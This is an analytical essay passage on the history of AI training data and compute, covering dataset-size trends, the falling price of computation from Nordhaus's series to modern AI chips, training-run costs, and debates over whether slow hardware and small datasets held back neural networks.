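A later starting date explains some of the difference between the first estimate and the other two, but the last two cover nearly the same years. The 2024 estimate comes from about 80 models and has a 95 per cent interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year (1.9-fold to 3.0-fold). The website's estimate of 3.7-fold a year is outside that interval.

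The most likely cause is the changing mix of models. The website's table lists 16 language models from 2017, 12 of which were trained on fewer than 100 million words. Seven of the 12 used either the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal text or WikiText-2, a set of about 2 million words from Wikipedia. University groups used these small sets to compare network designs, and a larger set would have spoiled the comparison. By 2025 the table no longer includes such models, and the smallest dataset that year has 3 trillion words or tokens. A line fitted to all the points rises steeply as the small models drop out, even if the largest datasets grow at a moderate pace.

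The largest datasets did grow more slowly. At the end of 2013, the largest in the table was the 33 billion words used to train Google's Word2Vec, a very simple network that learns which words occur in similar contexts. Alibaba's Qwen3, in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 1,100 times as much, which is growth of 1.8-fold a year. This comparison leaves out one higher entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That figure looks like an estimate worked back from compute. Dividing the model's training compute by six times the number of parameters it uses per token, about 5 billion, gives nearly the same result.

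In their 2022 study, Villalobos and Ho saw a jump around 2014 and 2015, after which small language datasets seemed to disappear. They wondered whether their small sample had produced the jump. It probably had, at least in part, because the later table includes many small datasets until 2020.

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on long-run trends, shows the same records in *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. According to the chart's page, the figures are comparable only within one field, but the page gives the unit for language as tokens in one place and words in another. A newer version, *Notable AI models*, draws on a database of more than 3,700 models. A model now also counts as notable if it cost over a million dollars to train, which favours large datasets in recent years. Both charts use Epoch AI's data, so neither is an independent check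 on Epoch AI's growth rates.

### Google's two trillion tokens

All these estimates are based mostly on neural networks, and including other language models changes the results. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described n-gram models that Google trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. A translation program can produce many possible English sentences for one French sentence, and the language model helps it choose the one that reads most like English.

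Instead of IBM's weighted average of long and short sequences, Google used a cruder method, which its researchers named Stupid Backoff. For the word c after the pair a b, the score S is:

S(c | a, b) = f(c | a, b), if the sequence a b c occurs in the training text

S(c | a, b) = α × S(c | b), if it does not

Here f(c | a, b) is again the share of occurrences of the sequence a b that were followed by c, and α is a penalty for using the shorter sequence. The scores for all possible next words need not add up to one, so they are not true probabilities. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain that the program can therefore skip the calculations that would make the scores add up to one, and that the work is easier to divide among many machines. The largest models held 300 billion different sequences.

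No neural network of the time could have used so much text. Even one with a million connections would have needed 6 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a single training pass. That is more than it took to train the Transformer ten years later, and 60,000 times the 2010 value on Sevilla and colleagues' early trend line.

By 2009, Google had released counts of word sequences from about a trillion tokens of web pages through the Linguistic Data Consortium. Few others had that much text. *Scaling to Billion-plus Word Corpora* (Pomikálek, Rychlý and Kilgarriff, 2009) describes a web collection that had reached 5.5 billion words, with a target of 20 billion. GPT-3's collection of 2020 was a quarter the size of Google's, and neural language models did not match Google's total until 2021 or 2022.

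| Series | Start | Middle | End | Growth per year, first part | Growth per year, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 27,000 words (Elman, 1990) | 6.4 million words (RNN LM, 2010) | 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3, 2025) | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| All language models | 583 million words (IBM, 1992) | 2 trillion tokens (Google, 2007) | 36 trillion tokens (Qwen3, 2025) | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

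RNN LM was a recurrent network from Johns Hopkins University. Each point in the table is a single model, so the rates are rough. A network from NEC and Princeton was trained on 850 million words in 2011, and using it as the middle point lowers the later neural rate to about 2.1-fold. Even then, neural networks show a leap after 2010, while the series for all language models had completed nearly three quarters of its growth, in orders of magnitude, by 2007. Much of the leap was neural networks catching up with the amounts of text that simpler programs already used.

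### How much text there is

The 2024 forecast also needed an estimate of how much public text exists. Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, because each input is a range and the ranges are lopsided. The 95 per cent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the size of the index is so uncertain.

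They then adjusted the estimate of 510 trillion tokens for quality and repeated use. Much web text is too poor to be useful, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it without harming the model much. Developers can also train on good text more than once. Each repetition helps less than the last, but together they can help as much as having three to five times the text. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and three to five times that is 300 to 500 trillion. The published figure for this "effective stock" is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

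As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much people write online. Adding up each year's output gave 3,100 trillion tokens. This is an upper limit, because it includes private messages and posts that search engines cannot reach. Using those would violate their writers' privacy, and no single company holds them all.

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed contain 33 to 40 trillion tokens, a little over a tenth of the effective stock. But that stock counts good text several times, and the same sets equal more than a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens behind it. Some tokens in these sets are pictures or synthetic text, which do not draw on the stock. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) added up sources one at a time and reached a lower limit. It estimated that developers might obtain perhaps 40 to 90 trillion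 tokens of English text by including more web pages and some less accessible sources.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected it to run out before 2026. Roughly half of that supply came from books, scientific papers and other selected sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repeated passes over the same text raised it again. Qwen3 was trained on more than three times the original estimate.

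The 2024 forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032. Disclosed datasets grew 2.4-fold between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen3 a year later, matching the forecast rate, but had not grown further by 2026, when DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The leading closed models could have larger datasets. The stock grows by at most 10 per cent a year on Villalobos and colleagues' assumptions, and paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Models write far more cheaply, and in 2024 OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

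In the 1990s, training data was limited by how little text existed in digital form. According to *New corpora from the web*, linguists started using search engines in the mid-1990s to find examples of usage on the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the web still had only 2.1 billion pages and 21 terabytes of data in 2000. If all of that data had been text, it would have been about 5 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on, but much of it was formatting code. In 1990, almost nobody used the internet, so collections like IBM's had to come from other sources.

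## How the price of computation has been measured

In 2007 Google could count the word sequences in two trillion tokens, but training even a small neural network on that much text would have been far too expensive. Whether a developer can afford a training run depends on how many operations a dollar buys. Economists and AI researchers have measured this number for different machines and periods, and their estimates of its doubling time range from eleven months to more than three years.

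### Building a price series

To build a price series, researchers choose a set of machines, rate their speeds on a common scale, find a price for each and correct for inflation. The simplest measure is speed per dollar. An Nvidia H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so it offered about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

Speed per dollar is not yet the price of a training run, because the chip still has most of its value when the run ends. The cost of one operation depends on how quickly the machine loses value and how much of the year it works:

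cost per operation = yearly cost of the machine / (speed × seconds of use per year)

The yearly cost of owning a computer includes its loss of value, interest on the purchase price and running costs such as electricity. A rental price already covers all of these, plus the owner's profit.

Correcting for inflation matters least over short periods, but over 35 years, leaving it out would understate an old machine's real price by a factor of almost three. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) makes the correction using American consumer prices, while others use an index for the whole economy.

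### Nordhaus's two centuries

The longest series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) by the economist William Nordhaus, which collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the PCs of 2006. It measures speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. On this scale the VAX 11/780, the usual reference machine for 1 MIPS, is as fast as 150 million people.

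No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition times for the oldest devices, then a formula that combined calculation speed with memory and input-output time, and finally suites of test programs. He calculated the yearly cost by adding operating costs to 10 per cent of the purchase price for interest and another 10 per cent for depreciation. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year.

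He gives his rates in logarithmic form, which can mislead. His figure for 1985 to 1995 is a logarithmic decline of 74.3 per cent a year, which means the price fell by 52 per cent a year, since e^−0.743 is 0.48. Each year, a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation as the year before.

| Period | Logarithmic decline in price per year | Growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
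| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 1.2-fold a year | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 2.1-fold a year | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.8-fold a year | 14 months |

At these rates, a dollar bought about 120 times as much computation in 1990 as in 1980, and about 860 times as much in 2000 as in 1990. Nordhaus's sample is also consistent with the plateau Moravec described. Its median machine was rated at exactly one VAX, or 1 MIPS, in the 1980s and at about 270 MIPS in the 1990s.

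Errors could build up in a series that links different tests. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a PC on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, compared with 410 billion in the linked series, which is close after a century and a half.

The choice of test matters more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two test suites on the same 30 PCs from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 38 per cent a year on one and 24 per cent on the other, and he could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, a suite of office programs gave a rate of 52 per cent a year, compared with 62 per cent on his own measure.

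Official price indexes fell much more slowly than Nordhaus's price of computation. The American government's index for computers and peripherals implies that prices halved every 3.9 years between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure halved every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. The official statisticians priced the features of a whole computer, such as its memory and disk. Nordhaus divided the computer's whole price by its speed alone, although the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of one Dell PC in 2005. His measure is more useful for neural networks because features such as a DVD drive do not help with training.

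### Graphics processors and AI chips

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI measured the next period using GPUs. They merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. They left out older GPUs because general-purpose programs could hardly use them and most makers had not published their speeds in FLOP/s. Speed per dollar at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent interval 2.24 to 2.72), less than half the pace of the last decade Nordhaus measured.

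The speed per dollar of the 26 GPUs in the list that AI researchers commonly used doubled faster, every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect that this is just because laboratories moved to better cards as their budgets grew, and they prefer the figure of about 2.5 years for the full list. Among the cards with the best speed per dollar in each month, it doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years.

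Epoch AI has compiled a sales-weighted series for AI chips by dividing the combined speed of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. The series covers 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Speed per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation (90 per cent interval 36 to 66), doubling every 1.7 years.

The growth was uneven. Speed per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 per cent a year, which is noticeably different from the rate given by a fitted line. A longer comparison, between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its GB300, also gives a doubling every 1.7 years. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, a 37-fold gain in speed per dollar.

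### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference between Nordhaus's rates and the later ones is probably a real slowdown, but the researchers also measured different things. Nordhaus mostly used speeds on test programs, while both Epoch AI series use the peak speed on the maker's data sheet. Peak speed doesn't include delays in fetching numbers from memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks memory size and bandwidth separately from computing speed.

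The GPU series measures speed at 32-bit precision, so it leaves out the gain a developer gets from switching to 16-bit numbers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the gain from shorter number formats at up to a factor of ten. A developer gets this gain only once, when switching formats. Among the 91 GPUs with known 16-bit speeds, speed per dollar in that format doubled every 2.3 years, hardly faster than at 32 bits.

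The newer series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format used. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it gets the same score in both formats. Some hardware still scores higher in shorter formats. The GPUs of 2021 were more than five times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, so their score was 2.8 times as high at 16 bits.

Prices are just as hard to compare. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so Epoch AI prices those at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100. An outside buyer would probably have to pay more for a TPU than Google does.

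Chips are also only part of the cost of computation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and attributes 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership to servers. Land, buildings and power equipment don't get cheaper as fast as chips do, so the full price of computation should fall more slowly than the price of chips.

### Moravec's forecast

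In 1998 Moravec used the falling price of computation to predict that home computers, by which he meant ones costing about $1,000, would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He got this figure by comparing the eye with robot vision. He estimated that a program would need 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as the human retina does, then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

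The forecast required computer speed to double every 15 to 22 months, a slower pace than the yearly doubling at the time. Going from the 500 MIPS of a typical AI program in 1998 to 100 million MIPS in the 2020s takes 17.6 doublings.

Makers no longer rate their processors in MIPS, so checking the figure means estimating MIPS from other specifications. An ordinary desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles per second and finishing four instructions per cycle, would do 320,000 MIPS. Even this generous estimate is about 300 times lower than the figure being checked.

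Graphics cards give a very different result. Nordhaus's conversions equate 1 MIPS with about 316,000 FLOP/s, so 100 million MIPS would be about 32 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card that went on sale in 2025 at $999, has a 32-bit peak of about 56 trillion FLOP/s. Equating 1 MIPS with the 140,000 FLOP/s that Dongarra measured on a VAX lowers the target to 14 trillion. Counting every instruction as one FLOP raises it to 100 trillion, and the card then falls short by almost half. All three comparisons favour the card, because they set its peak speed against ratings that came from running programs.

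Moravec rated Deep Blue much higher for chess than for other work, which supports counting the graphics card, within limits. By the same rule, a graphics card reaches his target for work such as filtering images and training neural networks, but not for ordinary programs. His forecast was good, since he derived the target from image processing.

Moravec was wrong about memory. He thought that computers would continue to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they had for decades, which would give the machine he predicted 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5080 has about 16,000 megabytes.

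### Splitting compute into price and spending

Falling prices explain only part of the growth in training compute, because developers have also spent more. The two are linked by an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending doubles and a dollar buys three times as many operations, compute grows sixfold.

The main study of spending is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41 models from late 2015 to 2023, each of which had one of the ten largest training runs when it came out. It estimates the cost of each run by adding the cost of electricity to the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that hardware loses 28 per cent of its value a year as better chips appear. OpenAI's hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but by this method the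 training run cost only $40 million.

By this method, the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on cloud rental prices were twice as high for the average run but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

The same formula gives a rough cost for Grok 4's training run. At the 2025 price, an H100 and its share of the server and network cost about $52,000. The run's 246 million chip-hours would then cost about $475 million if the chips were new, or $250 million if they had been losing value since the H100's release in 2022. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives about $310 million.

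Cottier and colleagues also projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. That looks less certain now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

The next table breaks down the yearly growth in compute since 2016. The first row shows the trend for milestone models after 2010, and the shares are measured in orders of magnitude.

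| | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.4-fold | 100% |
| Spending on a run | 2.4-fold | 59% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, GPUs used for AI | 1.4-fold | 23% |
| Residual | 1.3-fold | 18% |

The residual adds up to a factor of about 13 over nine and a half years. Shorter number formats, which could account for up to a factor of ten, could explain most of it, and better utilisation may have contributed. The residual could also come from comparing different models, because the compute trend covers milestone models in general and the cost trend covers only the largest. If spending grew 2.9-fold a year, the top of the interval, the residual would nearly disappear.

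The split is rougher for the whole period since 2010, because the cost data begin in late 2015. Compute rose by ten orders of magnitude along the trend line. Cheaper GPUs account for 2.3 of those orders of magnitude at the 32-bit rate, and lower precision accounts for up to one more.

The remainder only partly reflects higher spending, since many researchers also moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, which do far more arithmetic per dollar. Comparing the cost of training at each end of the trend line avoids this problem. A typical model of 2010 took 10¹⁵ FLOP, which cost about $30 at Nordhaus's 2006 price and perhaps $3 by 2010. The line reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025, which would cost $5 million to $10 million at Grok 4's cost per operation. Spending therefore grew by five to six and a half orders of magnitude, so developers' willingness to pay has mattered more than cheaper hardware since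 2010.

Chip sales data separate the effects of spending and speed per dollar more cleanly, because both figures come from the same records and together account for all the growth in computing power sold. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Speed per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose 40-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

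### What the companies spend

Company budgets have grown faster still. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 total.

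These totals do not belong in the identity for a single run because they cover other computing too. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's spending to computing for research and development, including experiments and failed runs, and $2.7 billion to running models for users. At the costs estimated above, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost less than 5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026.

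A company's bill can also grow because it pays more for the same computing power. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's filing, says that Anthropic spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute and infrastructure bill on short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Compute costs equalled 58 per cent of the company's revenue that quarter, as Dina (2026) also reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. A series of chip prices would not include the premium for short-term capacity, so dividing Anthropic's spending by the price of chips would overstate its computing power.

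The price of a result depends on how many operations it takes, as well as on the price of each operation. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware that doubled its speed per dollar every two years would have cut the cost only to about $250. Most of the remaining 50-fold reduction presumably came from better training methods, which needed fewer operations.

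### The 1989 run and Grok 4 at each other's prices

By Nordhaus's rule, the digit network's 72-hour run on a Sun-4/260 cost about $290, before running costs. A fifth of the machine's $39,900 price is about $8,000 a year, or $4 an hour over 2,000 hours of use. If the laboratory kept the machine busy day and night all year, the run cost $66.

At Grok 4's cost per operation, the same 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP would now cost about five millionths of a cent. Computing time isn't sold in such small amounts, and such a small network would leave most of an H100 idle, but even on a laptop the run would cost well under a cent.

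The two runs also show how much of the whole gap, nearly sixteen orders of magnitude, came from spending and how much from price. The cost of a run rose from between $66 and $290 to between $250 million and $475 million, which is six to seven orders of magnitude. The other nine to ten come from cheaper operations. The falling price has therefore contributed more than spending since 1989, although spending has contributed more since 2010. Correcting for inflation would shift almost half an order of magnitude from spending to price.

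Joining the published series gives a smaller fall in price. At Nordhaus's rates, the price fell by 4.8 orders of magnitude from 1989 to 2006. For the GPUs used for AI, it fell by another 2.8 by 2025 if their trend continued. Lower precision adds one more order of magnitude, which brings the total to 8.6. Neither series includes the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs, because it falls where the two series join, and this omission probably explains much of the shortfall.

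By Nordhaus's conversion, training Grok 4 in 51 days in 1990 would have taken about 360 trillion of that year's $1,000, 1-MIPS PCs. At $200 per PC for each 2,000 hours of use, the training would have cost $44 quadrillion, nearly 2,000 times the world's yearly economic output at the time. Nordhaus's own trend gives about ten times as much, because it reflects more typical machines and includes running costs. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took a fiftieth of the compute, would have cost about $850 trillion on the cheapest PCs, or 37 years of world output.

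## Whether small datasets and slow computers held neural networks back

Nobody could have paid for a modern language model at 1990 prices, but many of the more modest hopes researchers then had for neural networks also went largely unmet. In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides for a 2012 online course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues recall that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize the method in the 1980s, never stopped using it. He thinks the idea was right but the computers and datasets were far too small.

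### Hinton's diagnosis

The 2012 slides begin with the popular explanation of the failure, which is that neural networks, apart from convolutional ones, did not seem to make good use of several hidden layers, and support vector machines worked better. A support vector machine puts the input through a very large layer of fixed features and trains only one layer of weights on top. Support vector machines took less expertise than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had much fancier theory.

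Hinton then lists what he considers the real reasons: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, slides from about 2015, he raised the figures to millions of times too slow for computers and thousands of times too small for datasets. He still blamed the starting weights, and added that researchers had used the wrong non-linearity, the function each unit applies to the sum of its inputs.

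The figures on Hinton's two slides differ by a factor of a thousand for speed and ten for data, but the earlier slide is about why backpropagation failed in the 1990s, and the later one is about what was wrong with it in 1986. At Nordhaus's rates, a dollar bought about 1,700 times as much computation in 1995 as in 1985, and MNIST has eight times as many images as the postal digits of 1989. The two versions are consistent, though Hinton was probably giving rough orders of magnitude.

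The starting weights and the non-linearity are a different kind of problem, because fixing them costs almost nothing. On the way back through a network, the program multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's curve. The S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), has a slope of at most ¼. After seven layers, the slopes alone have shrunk the signal by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, and the lowest layers hardly learn unless large weights make up for it. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit instead:

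y = max(0, x)

Its slope is 1 whenever x is positive, so the signal passes through unchanged. Badly chosen starting weights do similar damage. Weights that are too small make the signals fade from layer to layer, and weights that are too large push the units onto the flat ends of the S-shaped curve.

A programmer in 1986 could have made both changes in a few lines of code. But the problem they fix gets worse as layers are added, so people whose computers could only train shallow networks had less reason to look for a solution.

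Hinton first tried to solve the problem with pre-training. The network learns to model the inputs one layer at a time, without labels, so backpropagation then only has to make small corrections. In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used this method on the TIMIT speech dataset and got 23.0 per cent of the speech sounds wrong. The best earlier result was 24.4 per cent and required averaging several models. TIMIT had been available since the early 1990s at the latest, so the improvement did not come from more data.

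It did take a larger network. The network had 11 frames of 39 numbers as input, four hidden layers of 2,000 units and 183 outputs. That made about 13 million connections, five times as many as in the largest Berkeley speech network of 1998. One training pass through TIMIT's 1.8 million frames would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 11 days on a good PC of 1997, and training takes many passes. In this case, slow computers and the missing method held researchers back, but the small dataset did not.

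### AlexNet and ImageNet

AlexNet is the obvious network for testing Hinton's figures because its success in 2012 convinced many researchers that he had been right. It needed ImageNet, a dataset that had taken years to build. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, started the dataset in 2007. Li had already built a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and had seen that recognition programs improved with larger and more varied sets. For ImageNet, she took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and looked for pictures of each on the internet.

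Li planned to pay students to check the pictures, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures, for a total of 42 million judgments.

Li then started a yearly contest with 1,000 of the categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 but were barely better than existing methods, so the data alone did not produce a breakthrough. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 16.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.1 per cent for the next best team.

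AlexNet does about 720 million multiply-adds per image, and Krizhevsky made about 90 passes through 1.2 million training images:

6 × 720 million × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The total amount of computation can be checked against the hardware. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.6 trillion FLOP/s. Doing that much computation in that time would mean running the cards at about 31 per cent of their peak speed, which is normal.

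| | Digit network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 | 590 |
| Images processed, counting repeats | 167,693 | 108 million | 640 |
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,100 |
| Training compute, FLOP | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 million |
| Average speed, FLOP/s | 250,000 | 1 trillion | 4 million |

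Hinton's speed figures hold up well. Krizhevsky's cards were millions of times as fast as the Sun-4 of 1989 and about 7,000 times as fast as a good PC of 1997. His data figures look about ten times too high, since AlexNet trained on 165 times as many images as the digit network and only 20 times as many as MNIST has for training. Counting all 14 million ImageNet pictures would raise the ratios to 1,900 and 230, as he said, but AlexNet did not train on all of them.

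These ratios show how much data and computing power AlexNet had, which may be more than it needed. Faster computers had already improved results on smaller datasets. Dan Cireşan's record-breaking network of 2010 learned from the same 60,000 MNIST digits that researchers had used since the 1990s, plus distorted copies of them. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from the same Swiss laboratory, won four image-recognition contests. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, those results did not change the field because the datasets were small. People who worked on photographs were not persuaded until they saw results on ImageNet.

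### Karpathy's experiment

AlexNet changed the data, the computing power and some of the methods at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Andrej Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of the 1989 digit network makes their effects easier to separate, because he changed one or two things at a time. The original network misread 102 of the 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy, trained on shrunken MNIST digits, misread 82, so his version of the task may have been slightly easier. His copy took 90 seconds to train on a laptop, while the original took three days.

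Karpathy first changed how the error was measured. The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy had the network give a probability for each digit and penalised it for giving the right one a low probability. It then classified every training image correctly but made 87 mistakes on the test, slightly more than before. The network was overfitting, which means it fitted the particular images it had seen without learning much more about digits in general.

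He next switched to AdamW, a modern way of choosing the size of each weight's step, which reduced the errors to 72. He then shifted the training images by up to one pixel in each direction, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, and increased the number of passes from 23 to 60. These two changes reduced the errors to 43. Finally, he switched to rectified linear units, increased the number of passes to 80, and added dropout, which switches off some of the units at random during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

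| Version | Training images | Passes | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| New measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
| Shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | Not given | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors without any new images, while seven times as much data removed a third. Of these methods, the shifted images helped most, and they are in effect a substitute for more data. Rectified linear units made little difference by themselves, probably because this network has too few layers for the error signal to fade much.

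All of this would have taken more computing time. At the Sun-4's speed, 80 passes would have taken ten to twelve days. Training on 50,000 images for 100 passes means processing five million images, 30 times as many as in 1989, which would have taken about three months on the Sun-4. Fewer passes might have been enough, but a group with one workstation still could not have made much use of a larger dataset.

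The smaller differences in the table, such as the drop from 32 to 24 errors, may be due to chance, which can easily change a count of about 30 by five or six. Karpathy also judged his changes on the same test digits he used to report his results, which makes the modern methods look a little better than they are.

The larger limitation of Karpathy's experiment is that reading digits is a relatively easy task. There are only ten digits, each looks fairly similar from one writer to the next, and a network with 9,760 parameters already got 95 per cent of them right in 1989. The experiment shows that the 1989 group could have read digits better with methods it did not know. It doesn't show whether those methods would have let a workstation recognise a thousand kinds of object, because Karpathy kept the network the same size. He thought further progress would have required a larger network and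 therefore a bigger computer.

Early neural networks were also good at recognising digits. In the 1990s banks used LeCun's networks to process cheques, and at one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. According to Understanding AI, the networks had trouble with larger and more complicated images, and Hinton's argument matters most for those.

### Hanson's objection

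In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec, in effect, why researchers had not used faster computers if slow ones were the problem. Hanson argued that if the pace of AI depended on the typical researcher's computer, firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up the field. If it depended on the fastest machine available to anyone, he argued, Moravec's plateau at 1 MIPS was irrelevant.

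Moravec's main explanation was money. He added that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had not believed AI needed great computing power, and had passed this attitude on to generations of students. He also gave an example in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. These researchers would have enough power in year 20. If only ten researchers shared the same equipment budget, each would have a $10 million machine, and they would have enough power by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, because many discoveries depend on luck.

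Hanson pointed out that this needed a production function, a formula for how fast research goes with a given number of people and a given amount of computing. People now use such formulas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Moravec's example, the number of researchers falls from 1,000 to ten while total computing power stays the same. Progress would fall to 0.01^0.55, or 8 per cent of its former speed. Under this formula, Moravec could believe without contradiction that computing power limited AI and still refuse to fire anyone. But Greenblatt devised the formula for today's AI companies, and it leaves out cases where a single large experiment is worth more than a hundred small ones, such as AlexNet, which three people produced.

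Hanson's second objection was stronger. Moravec's best examples were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson said that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and faster machines would not obviously help there. Moravec answered that intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but maintained that computing power was limiting the pace of progress for the time being.

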